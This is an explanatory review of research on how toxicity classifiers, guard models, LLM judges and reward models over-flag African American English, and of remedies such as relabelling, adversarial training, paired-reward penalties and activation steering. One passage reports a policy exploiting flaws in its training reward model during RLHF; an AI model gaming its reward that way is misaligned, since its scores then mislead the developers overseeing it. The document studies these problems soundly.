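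Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations using both Perspective API and human labellers. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 by both measures. Without the instruction, the advantage disappeared. The agreement between the two measures is some reassurance about toxicity overall, but labellers would also agree with the classifier if they misread AAE in the same way.

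The least toxic model in that test was an earlier version trained only on examples of good replies. Its text also followed from the prompt least well, and labellers liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken replies, so a low toxicity score may just mean that a model writes very little.

Bai and colleagues tracked harmlessness during training by using the reward model to score the policy's replies to prompts kept out of training. They also tested the reward model on a separate set of chatbot conversations that people had labelled for harm, where it gave harmful replies significantly lower scores. That result supports the reward model's scores in general, but the test did not check whether the same reply scores differently in two dialects.

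### How much research depended on Perspective API?

Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used Perspective API. Researchers tested the classifier itself in 83 papers, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50 and to filter training data in 29. Perspective API was free and fast, and once benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts relied on it, researchers had to keep using it to compare their results with earlier ones.

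Those comparisons were less reliable than they looked, because users could not choose which version of the classifier scored their text. A later version labelled 49% fewer RealToxicityPrompts snippets as toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older published score could have mistaken an update to the classifier for progress in safety.

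Some updating was necessary because slurs and coded insults change. The update may have reduced the bias against AAE, but Hartmann and colleagues do not report the changes by dialect.

Perspective API also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. This matters little for a tweet, but it would have left most of a long chatbot reply unscored.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to check old results, but not to score a new model's output.

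### When the same error trains and grades a model

The classifier in the earlier example wrongly flags 5% of harmless SAE text and 20% of harmless AAE text. In that example, a model writes 1,000 harmless replies, 100 of them in AAE. After a developer trains the model to avoid the classifier's flags, it writes only 10 replies in AAE.

| | SAE replies flagged | AAE replies flagged | Measured toxicity |
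|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 6.5% |
| After training | about 50 of 990 | 2 of 10 | about 5.2% |

Measured toxicity falls by about a fifth, although the model never wrote anything toxic. The whole improvement comes from losing AAE.

Using a different classifier for the evaluation helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two classifiers trained on labels from similar annotators may both treat casual swearing as abuse. Bai and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to grade it. The two scores agreed at first, but later the second reward model gave lower scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting flaws in the first. This method can reveal a flaw that only one reward model has. If crowdworkers misread AAE throughout the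 data, both reward models could learn the error and the scores would still agree. Bai and colleagues caution that the two models' failures may be correlated.

Welbl and colleagues filtered some of their training data with Perspective API because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. To filter the model's output, they used a separate classifier so that Perspective API would not be used for both filtering and evaluation. They trained this classifier on Civil Comments, so it may still share some of Perspective API's errors.

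Hartmann and colleagues argue that this circularity affects the field's most influential resources. Researchers used Perspective API to label data, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective API again to grade the models. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not measure how much this inflated reported gains. The obvious way to measure it is to have people rate the models' outputs.

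### Where human raters and Perspective API disagreed

In Welbl and colleagues' study, the strongest combinations of methods cut the automatically measured probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 44% for the original model to 1%. The researchers also collected human ratings for 300 continuations per model, each rated by at least three people. On average, the human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so detoxification did remove real abuse.

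As detoxification got stronger, raters considered fewer of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be toxic. After the strongest methods, most of these high scores were false positives. Identity terms were a common cause of these errors. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

When abuse becomes rare, the share of a classifier's flags that are wrong unavoidably rises. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic continuations and 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 continuations are toxic, it makes 80 correct flags and 45 wrong ones. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic continuations, it makes 8 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, so about 86% of its flags are wrong. Lowering the score further mostly teaches the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.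 These last reductions could harm AAE speakers more than the earlier ones.

Welbl and colleagues also compared dialects, using AAE and white-aligned tweets as prompts. In the table, the Perspective API columns show the share of prompts with at least one continuation scored as toxic. The human columns show the average rating of single continuations, from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

| Model | Perspective API, AAE prompts | Perspective API, white-aligned prompts | Human raters, AAE prompts | Human raters, white-aligned prompts |
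|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 72% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training filter | 22% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to Perspective API, the filtered model was still about 1.6 times as likely to produce something toxic after an AAE tweet. The human raters saw no such gap, but a developer who relied on the automatic score might have kept trying to close it.

This is the most direct evidence that an evaluation can repeat the classifiers' error, but it is limited. The raters judged only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. For the model without the extra filter, the margin of error on the difference between dialects is roughly 0.09, almost as large as the ratings, so a real difference could have gone undetected. The automatic measure also counts only the worst of 25 continuations, which can exaggerate a small difference.

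The raters received no guidance about dialect, unlike the workers in Sap and colleagues' experiment. Welbl and colleagues defend this by arguing that a language model has no identity, so its output should not include reclaimed slurs even if members of a group can use them safely. That is a reasonable argument for flagging slurs in a chatbot's replies, but it does not justify flagging dialect grammar, such as a missing "is".

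Perspective API also flags harmless swearing in newer models' output. *HateBench* (2025) tested hate-speech detectors on text from several language models. Perspective API correctly classified 81.5% of the non-hateful samples from GPT-3.5, but only 46.3% of those from GPT-4. A likely reason is that 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful samples contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Text can be toxic without being hateful, so some of these flags may be correct by Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity. But the score would have been badly misleading as a measure of hate speech.

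### Do the replacements do better?

Some alternatives to Perspective API share some of its faults. Hartmann and colleagues describe Detoxify as the most used open alternative. Its developers trained it on Jigsaw's public datasets, and they warn in their documentation that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name, so the problem of unannounced updates remains.

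#### Guard models and reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

WildGuard, the guard model that the Qwen team used to check its results, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful and nearly all the derogatory uses too, so it was reacting to the words regardless of what people meant. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses at high rates, especially those with the n-word.

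Most systems did worst on posts containing the n-word, where nearly all of them agreed with the community's judgement less often than chance would predict. Llama 3, a general language model, had the highest agreement on these posts, but it was only 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Chance and Chang's test was harder than ordinary moderation. The annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the group in question, but a system that sees only the post cannot know this. WildGuard's developers also designed it for conversations with chatbots, not for social media posts. Every post contained a slur, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how often WildGuard flags AAE posts that contain no slurs. Most of the systems date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

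Some newer systems apply a written policy that developers can change. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language does not violate its hate-speech policy, its average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma had become more lenient overall, and they conclude that it was no better at telling the two apart.

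The results for harmless image requests are mixed. Kim and colleagues, who found almost no false flags from OpenAI's moderation service in either dialect, also tested PromptGuard, which adds learned instructions to a request to steer an image generator away from unsafe content. PromptGuard noticeably pulled the image away from the request for 20.2% of harmless SAE prompts and 43.6% of the AAE versions. Another method, which steers the image as it forms, had this effect on 1% or less of the prompts in both dialects. The measure is coarse because an image can differ from the request for reasons other than censorship. Still, the contrast between the methods suggests that a safety system need not treat the two dialects so differently.

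#### Language models as judges

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, gave three fairly small language models a scoring guide and had them rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties, including ten English dialects whose text was generated by rules. Their "dialectal consistency" score is 100% minus the average difference in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects. For English, the models scored between 96.1% and 97.8%, and all three were most accurate on standard English.

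High consistency does not rule out over-flagging. Suppose a judge rates 100 harmless and 100 toxic statements in each dialect:

| | Harmless statements wrongly flagged | Toxic statements missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 10 | 20 | 85% |
| AAE | 20 | 10 | 85% |

The consistency score would be 100%, even though the judge flags harmless AAE twice as often. Faisal and colleagues' English figure also averages over all ten dialects, and rule-generated dialect has none of the casual swearing that causes many of the errors in real posts. The bigger weakness they found was that the judges matched human ratings only 49% of the time across all varieties, though the rating scale had several levels.

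Language models can also misread the tone of AAE. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared how well different systems recognise emotions in tweets. The best-performing systems wrongly detected anger or disgust more often in AAE tweets than in other tweets, and GPT-4o-mini missed joy at least 3.5 times as often. Emotion and toxicity are different, but a judge that mistakes a joyful message for an angry one could easily rate it as more hostile.

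The choice of judge can change the result of a safety evaluation even when dialect plays no part. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open models, reports that estimates of how often models comply with harmful requests depend strongly on the judge when the output is borderline. Casual swearing and ambiguous phrases such as "beat his ass" are likely to be borderline. Audits also seldom examine dialect. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), for example, compared the fairness of four moderation services by attributes such as gender and ethnicity.

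A safety evaluation that uses a language model as its judge can still depend on a classifier. *RedVox* (2026), a safety test of speech models, used GPT-5.5 to judge more than 62,000 replies. GPT-5.5 read each reply together with the user's request, context that Perspective API never had. But OpenAI's moderation service flagged about 300 items, which were left without a judgement. The researchers inspected 50 of these, found that all the replies were safe, and recorded all 300 as safe refusals. So few items could hardly affect the overall results, but in a test with many AAE speakers, a moderation service that over-flagged their dialect would cause some of the model's helpful answers to be recorded as refusals.

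## Can the bias be reduced, and how should a fair reward treat dialect?

Researchers have reduced toxicity classifiers' over-flagging of African American English (AAE), but usually by only a few percentage points. Correcting the labels helped more than training a classifier to ignore dialect, and at least one method made a classifier miss more abuse. There is less evidence on how to reduce bias in reward models, because Mire and colleagues measured the bias but did not test a remedy.

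Researchers also disagree about the goal. Many Black Americans want chatbots to use Standard American English in formal settings and want to choose the dialect themselves elsewhere. A sensible default is therefore to reward a reply equally in Standard American English or African American English, unless the user has asked for one of them.

### Three standards of fairness

The remedies aim at different standards:

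- Equal false positive rates: the model wrongly flags the same share of harmless texts in AAE and in SAE.
- Equal scores for pairs: two texts with the same meaning, one in each dialect, get the same score.
- The user's choice: the chatbot replies in the dialect the user wants.

A reward can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a user asks for a chilli recipe written in AAE, and before training, the chatbot would write it in AAE only 5% of the time. The table below compares three invented reward models, each of which classifies a score below 0.5 as unsafe. The last column uses the earlier formula with $\beta = 0.1$.

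| Reward model | Score of SAE reply | Score of AAE reply | AAE share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.7% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.95 | 74% |

If every harmless pair got these scores, none of the models would flag a harmless reply, so all three would have equal false positive rates. Only B gives the pair equal scores. But B doesn't change the chatbot's existing behavior, so the user still gets SAE 95% of the time. With C, she usually gets what she asked for, because C scores the two dialects differently.

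Equal scores for pairs do not guarantee equal false positive rates either. If a classifier flags a certain swear word in any dialect, a pair with that word in both versions gets equal scores. The classifier will still flag harmless AAE posts more often if they contain the word more often.

A developer can also narrow a gap by making the classifier worse for everyone. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, tried to make toxicity classifiers fairer to comments that mention identities such as "gay" or "Muslim" by training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without such mentions. In one of their models, the reported rate of wrong flags rose from 4% to 24% for comments that mentioned an identity and from 2% to 20% for the rest. The ratio between the groups fell from 2 to 1.2, but only because the model flagged far more harmless comments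 of both kinds.

### What do AAE speakers want from a chatbot?

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* includes a survey of 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE. For each of seven situations, such as a work assistant, a customer service bot and a tool that completes emails, they could choose SAE, AAE, automatic matching of the user's dialect, a switch that the user controls, or no preference. SAE and the switch were the most popular choices overall. Respondents leaned towards SAE for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

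AAE speakers have rated chatbots that write AAE lower than expected. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 written dialogues between a user and a professional, such as a doctor or teacher, and had language models rewrite the professional's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who often use AAE rated the results. The SAE version had the best average score on every quality, even similarity to the rater, and led by a wide margin on trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Heavy AAE generally scored worst.

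The results changed when the chatbot spoke aloud. Eight students rated it higher on most qualities when it had an African American voice, and they rated that voice highest when it read SAE text. The spoken chatbot also seemed warmer with a little AAE in its wording than with a standard American voice and SAE wording.

This study is weak evidence against matching a user's dialect, because Finch and colleagues translated only the chatbot's lines. The raters judged a chatbot that used AAE with someone who presumably had not. They also read or heard finished conversations instead of having their own, and they all came from one university. The heavy version relied on respelled words, which Finch and colleagues suspect made it seem exaggerated and offensive. The researchers had asked for the voice of a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most of the models sounded more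 like a young man.

#### For and against matching the user's dialect

The reason to match a user's dialect is strongest when a language model continues or edits that person's own writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives the example of a tweet that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of the six models tested preferred to continue it with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". A writing tool with that preference would replace the user's voice. The paper cites *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), a study of how Black users experience AI writing tools, as evidence that such corrections are hurtful.

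Mire and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers describe frustration at having to switch to SAE before a system will work properly for them. But a chatbot could remove the need to switch by understanding AAE, without having to write it.

The main worry about matching is that language models overdo the dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Black American annotators rated, from −2 to 2, how strongly they agreed that a text contained AAE features. Transcribed interviews averaged 0.18, while GPT-4o-mini's continuations of them averaged 1.18. Annotators did not find most of the machine-written AAE mocking, but they slightly agreed that Llama 3's continuations of tweets sounded like someone making fun of Black speech. They agreed as strongly as the scale allowed that one continuation by another model, full of spellings such as "mah" and "dat", sounded that way.

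Automatic matching also requires the system to guess the user's dialect, which can amount to guessing race. Mire and colleagues warn that models that interpret AAE more accurately could increase surveillance of its speakers. A participant in *Should AI Mimic People?* feared what an AI system might do with a detail such as membership of a Black honour society.

A setting that lets users choose the dialect of the responses avoids most of these problems. It also gives developers a clear rule that the reward should favour a dialect only when the user has chosen it. A prompt that contains AAE is weaker evidence of what the user wants, since many people who write AAE may still prefer a bank's chatbot to answer in SAE.

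### Making toxicity classifiers fairer

#### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* tests adversarial training, which tries to stop a classifier from using dialect as a clue. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. One network uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and a second, the adversary, uses them to predict whether it is in AAE. The researchers trained the adversary to detect AAE, then trained the other two parts to reduce

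$$\alpha\,L_{\text{abuse}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{hide}}.$$

$L_{\text{abuse}}$ measures mistakes in classifying abuse. $L_{\text{hide}}$ is lowest when the adversary can only guess, giving AAE a probability of 0.5. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which put 95% of the weight on hiding the dialect, and alternated the two steps for ten rounds.

The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly marked AAE tweets as offensive or abusive. The outside tweets are 20,000 tweets from the collection used to build the dialect-alignment classifier. The researchers assumed that all 20,000 were harmless.

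| Training dataset | Test tweets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | AAE tweets in the same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Outside AAE tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | AAE tweets in the same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Outside AAE tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the Founta dataset, the method kept two or three of every 100 harmless AAE tweets from being wrongly flagged as toxic and lowered overall accuracy by about one point. With the Davidson dataset, it made the results slightly worse. Annotators had marked 97% of that dataset's AAE tweets as toxic, so the test set had only 49 harmless ones, which the researchers think was too few for a fair test. The result may also reflect a limit of the method, because a classifier can hardly learn to separate toxicity from dialect when nearly every AAE tweet is labeled toxic.

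The study gives no false positive rates for SAE, so it is unclear whether the gap between the dialects narrowed. Longer training did not help, because the classifier's accuracy collapsed before the dialect information was gone.

#### Filtering or relabelling the data

Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on the Founta dataset. In one, they trained the full classifier together with a simple model whose only input was a tweet's estimated dialect. The simple model accounted for whatever dialect could predict, so training put less pressure on the full classifier to learn it. They then discarded the simple model. In another, they kept only the one-third of tweets that were hardest for a classifier to learn, on the theory that models learn shortcuts from easy examples.

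The researchers also tried changing the labels. GPT-3 rewrote AAE tweets in SAE, guided by four example translations. If a classifier judged the SAE version of a tweet labelled toxic to be harmless, the researchers changed the original's label to non-toxic. For example, "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" and was relabelled non-toxic. They relabelled 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of these changes and on average agreed with 84%.

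The table's last two columns show how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had stated their race. The 12,000 tweets had no toxicity labels.

| Method | AAE false positive rate | White authors flagged | African American authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
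| Relabelling | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Relabelling did best on both tests. Keeping the hardest third reduced false positives on AAE almost as much, but the classifier then flagged African American authors 1.84 times as often as white authors, up from 1.74 times. A developer who checked only the false positive rate would have missed this increase.

The relabelling experiment doesn't show how much the translation contributed. Zhou and colleagues removed toxic labels only from AAE tweets, so the classifier would probably have flagged less AAE whichever tweets they had picked. Relabelling the same number of toxic AAE tweets at random would have given them a comparison. They also warn against using GPT-3 for the translation in practice, because its training data probably contained little AAE and it can add toxic language.

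#### A second opinion from a specialist classifier

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, added a second toxicity classifier for AAE. A general classifier first classifies every tweet. If it marks a tweet as toxic and the dialect-alignment classifier estimates the probability of AAE at 60% or more, the second classifier makes the final decision. The researchers built this second classifier by further training a language model on unlabelled tweets by African American authors, then training it to recognise toxicity using only the AAE tweets in the labelled datasets.

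On the Founta dataset, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, with no loss of overall accuracy. But the test set had only 117 AAE tweets, and annotators had marked about 17 of them as harmless, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet, averaged over ten training runs.

The specialist classifier learned from the same biased labels. After the change, the system still marked AAE tweets as toxic 3.2 times as often as SAE tweets, which is about the ratio in the annotators' labels. Halevy and colleagues conclude that fully addressing the problem will require relabelling the datasets or building new ones.

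#### Asking AAE speakers to label the data

Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators, which deals with the misreading directly. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* shows that such recruitment is practical, since its researchers hired 228 Black American annotators online, who made 8,654 judgements. Recruiting by race alone may not be enough, because Black and white annotators in the 2021 study of annotators' attitudes did not differ significantly in how toxic they rated AAE. Knowledge of the dialect and clear guidance about casual swearing may matter more.

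Adding a few AAE speakers to a general pool would also change little if developers keep using majority votes. Suppose 10% of annotators speak AAE and five random annotators label each post. The chance that AAE speakers form a majority is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{5-k}\approx 0.9\%.$$

A better plan is to send posts that may be in AAE to people who know the dialect. For preference data, AAE speakers would also need to judge some pairs of replies that differ in dialect.

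### Correcting a reward model

One method is to train the reward model on pairs that mix the dialects. A developer takes an ordinary comparison between two SAE replies, obtains AAE versions of both, and adds comparisons in which the better reply is in AAE and the worse one in SAE, or the reverse. The better reply still wins each time, so dialect no longer helps to predict the winner. (Barnhart and colleagues' translated pairs did not mix the dialects.)

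Suppose the better reply deserves a lead of 1 point, and the reward model takes 0.5 points off anything in AAE. In the mixed pairs, the lead becomes 0.5 when the better reply is in AAE and 1.5 when the worse one is. The average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(0.5)-\log\sigma(1.5)\big]\approx 0.338,$$

compared with 0.313 for a lead of 1 in both pairs. Training would therefore reduce the AAE penalty, but the difference in loss is small.

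The developer can add a stronger incentive by penalising the gap between the scores of matching replies:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\big(r(x, y_{\text{AAE}}) - r(x, y_{\text{SAE}})\big)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a gap of 0.5 points adds 0.25 to the loss, about ten times as much as it adds in the mixed pairs. But if $\lambda$ is too large, the reward model can reduce the penalty by giving almost every reply the same score.

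Halevy and colleagues' results for toxicity classifiers show this risk is real. They tested MinDiff, which penalises differences between the scores of two groups. On the Founta dataset, its average F1 score, which falls with both wrong flags and missed toxicity, was 0.43, compared with 0.90 for their ensemble. Its results varied so widely between runs that some classifiers had probably given nearly every tweet the same label. But MinDiff compares groups of unrelated texts, and few harmless AAE tweets were available. A penalty on matched replies would give the model a more precise target.

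There is also some encouraging evidence from reward models. Wu and colleagues trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which made the models more reliable under other kinds of rewording as well. Their paraphrases were not in AAE, so the approach still needs to be tested on dialect.

Neither method would fix the chess example, in which both replies were in SAE and the user's dialect changed which one scored higher. For that, a developer would have to compare the gap between an answer $y$ and a refusal $z$ across the two versions of the question:

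$$\big[r(x_{\text{AAE}},y)-r(x_{\text{AAE}},z)\big]-\big[r(x_{\text{SAE}},y)-r(x_{\text{SAE}},z)\big].$$

With the scores in that example, this is $(0.50-0.60)-(0.80-0.60)=-0.30$. Training could penalise the square of this number. This would not correct any bonus or penalty that applies equally to all replies to an AAE prompt, but such a bonus or penalty has no effect on the chatbot.

All of these methods depend on good pairs. If a program writes the AAE, the reward model may only learn not to penalize that program's odd spellings. Pairs written by AAE speakers would avoid this, but would be slow and expensive to collect in large numbers. Mire and colleagues also caution that more data may leave deeper biases from pretraining in place. Developers who want to respect a user's choice of dialect would also have to leave out prompts that ask for a particular one, since the two replies to those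 prompts should score differently.

### Steering a finished model

Developers can also adjust a language model after training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, published in July 2026, tests activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes but leaves its weights unchanged. The researchers ran 7,000 matching AAE and SAE texts through each of six models and averaged the difference in these numbers to get a "dialect direction" from SAE towards AAE. They then found the four layers of each model where the preference for SAE seemed easiest to change, and added a small step in the AAE direction at those layers.

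In one test, each model chose between an SAE and an AAE ending for the same text. When the text was in AAE, steering raised the share of AAE endings by 18 to 24 percentage points, for example from 39% to 58% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Light retraining with LoRA, the best alternative, raised it by 6 to 12 points. When the text was in SAE, steering changed the share by no more than 3 points, so it did not simply make the models favor AAE whatever the dialect of the text.

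The side effects were mostly small. Scores on general knowledge and maths tests changed by at most 2.5 points. Perplexity on SAE rose by less than 5% for five of the models, but by 19% for Phi-3.

Three native AAE speakers also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered version 10% of the time. They found exaggerated AAE in 5% of the steered texts and 35% of the unsteered ones, which suggests that steering can avoid caricature. But the raters belonged to the research team, and all the texts came from tweets.

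Steering helps with the user's choice of dialect, because a developer could turn it on when a user asks for AAE. It does not correct the reward model, and the study did not test any reward models. The closest result is for labelling the sentiment of tweets, where steering made Phi-4 give the AAE and SAE versions the same label 86% of the time, up from 74%. After steering, every model still gave different labels to at least 14% of the pairs.

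### Would fewer flags let more abuse through?

A classifier that flags less AAE may also miss abuse written in it, or abuse aimed at the people who speak it. Most of these studies cannot rule this out. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* and Zhou and colleagues report overall accuracy or F1 scores, which do not show how much abuse the classifiers missed in each dialect. Halevy and colleagues did measure it. In the table, the "toxic" rows combine all four of their datasets and the "hateful" rows combine three:

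| Label | Classifier | Harmless AAE flagged | AAE abuse missed | Harmless SAE flagged | SAE abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | General | 30.0% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 15.6% |
| Toxic | With AAE specialist | 27.7% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 15.2% |
| Hateful | General | 3.5% | 52.4% | 2.4% | 53.4% |
| Hateful | With AAE specialist | 0.8% | 79.5% | 2.1% | 54.9% |

For the "toxic" label, the general classifier missed almost none of the toxic tweets in AAE and about a sixth of those in SAE. It could therefore become considerably more lenient towards AAE before it missed as large a share there as it already did in SAE. For the "hateful" label, the objection is justified. The specialist cut false flags on AAE from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the system then missed about four in five AAE tweets that annotators had called hateful. The specialist reviews only tweets that the general classifier has flagged, so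 it can remove flags but not add them.

Some of the "missed" tweets may have been wrongly labelled toxic. Halevy and colleagues read all 17 AAE tweets that their system got wrong in one run, ten of which it had failed to flag. They thought five of the ten were not toxic and could not tell with two more. The other three were toxic, and two of those attacked Black people. The general classifier had flagged both, but the dialect-alignment classifier classified them as AAE and the specialist classifier labelled them non-toxic. One insulted Black people using spellings such as "da" and "wit dat". Any system more lenient towards AAE could make the same mistake when people imitate the dialect to mock its speakers.

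Flagging every swear word also gives little protection against abuse. Zhou and colleagues tested their classifiers on 3,000 invented sentences, 300 of them toxic but with hardly any swearing, and all the classifiers did poorly. A classifier trained to rely less on swear words did somewhat better on these sentences, and its false positive rate on tweets with ordinary swear words fell from 65% to 44%. But its accuracy on the normal test set dropped from 94% to 90%, partly because many tweets containing swear words are abusive.

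Requiring the AAE and SAE versions of a reply to score equally would handle this problem better than a general reduction in flags. An insult in AAE would then have to score the same as its SAE version, so the reward model could not score it more leniently. For this to work, developers would need to include harmful replies as well as harmless ones among the pairs, and have AAE speakers check that translated insults are still insulting.
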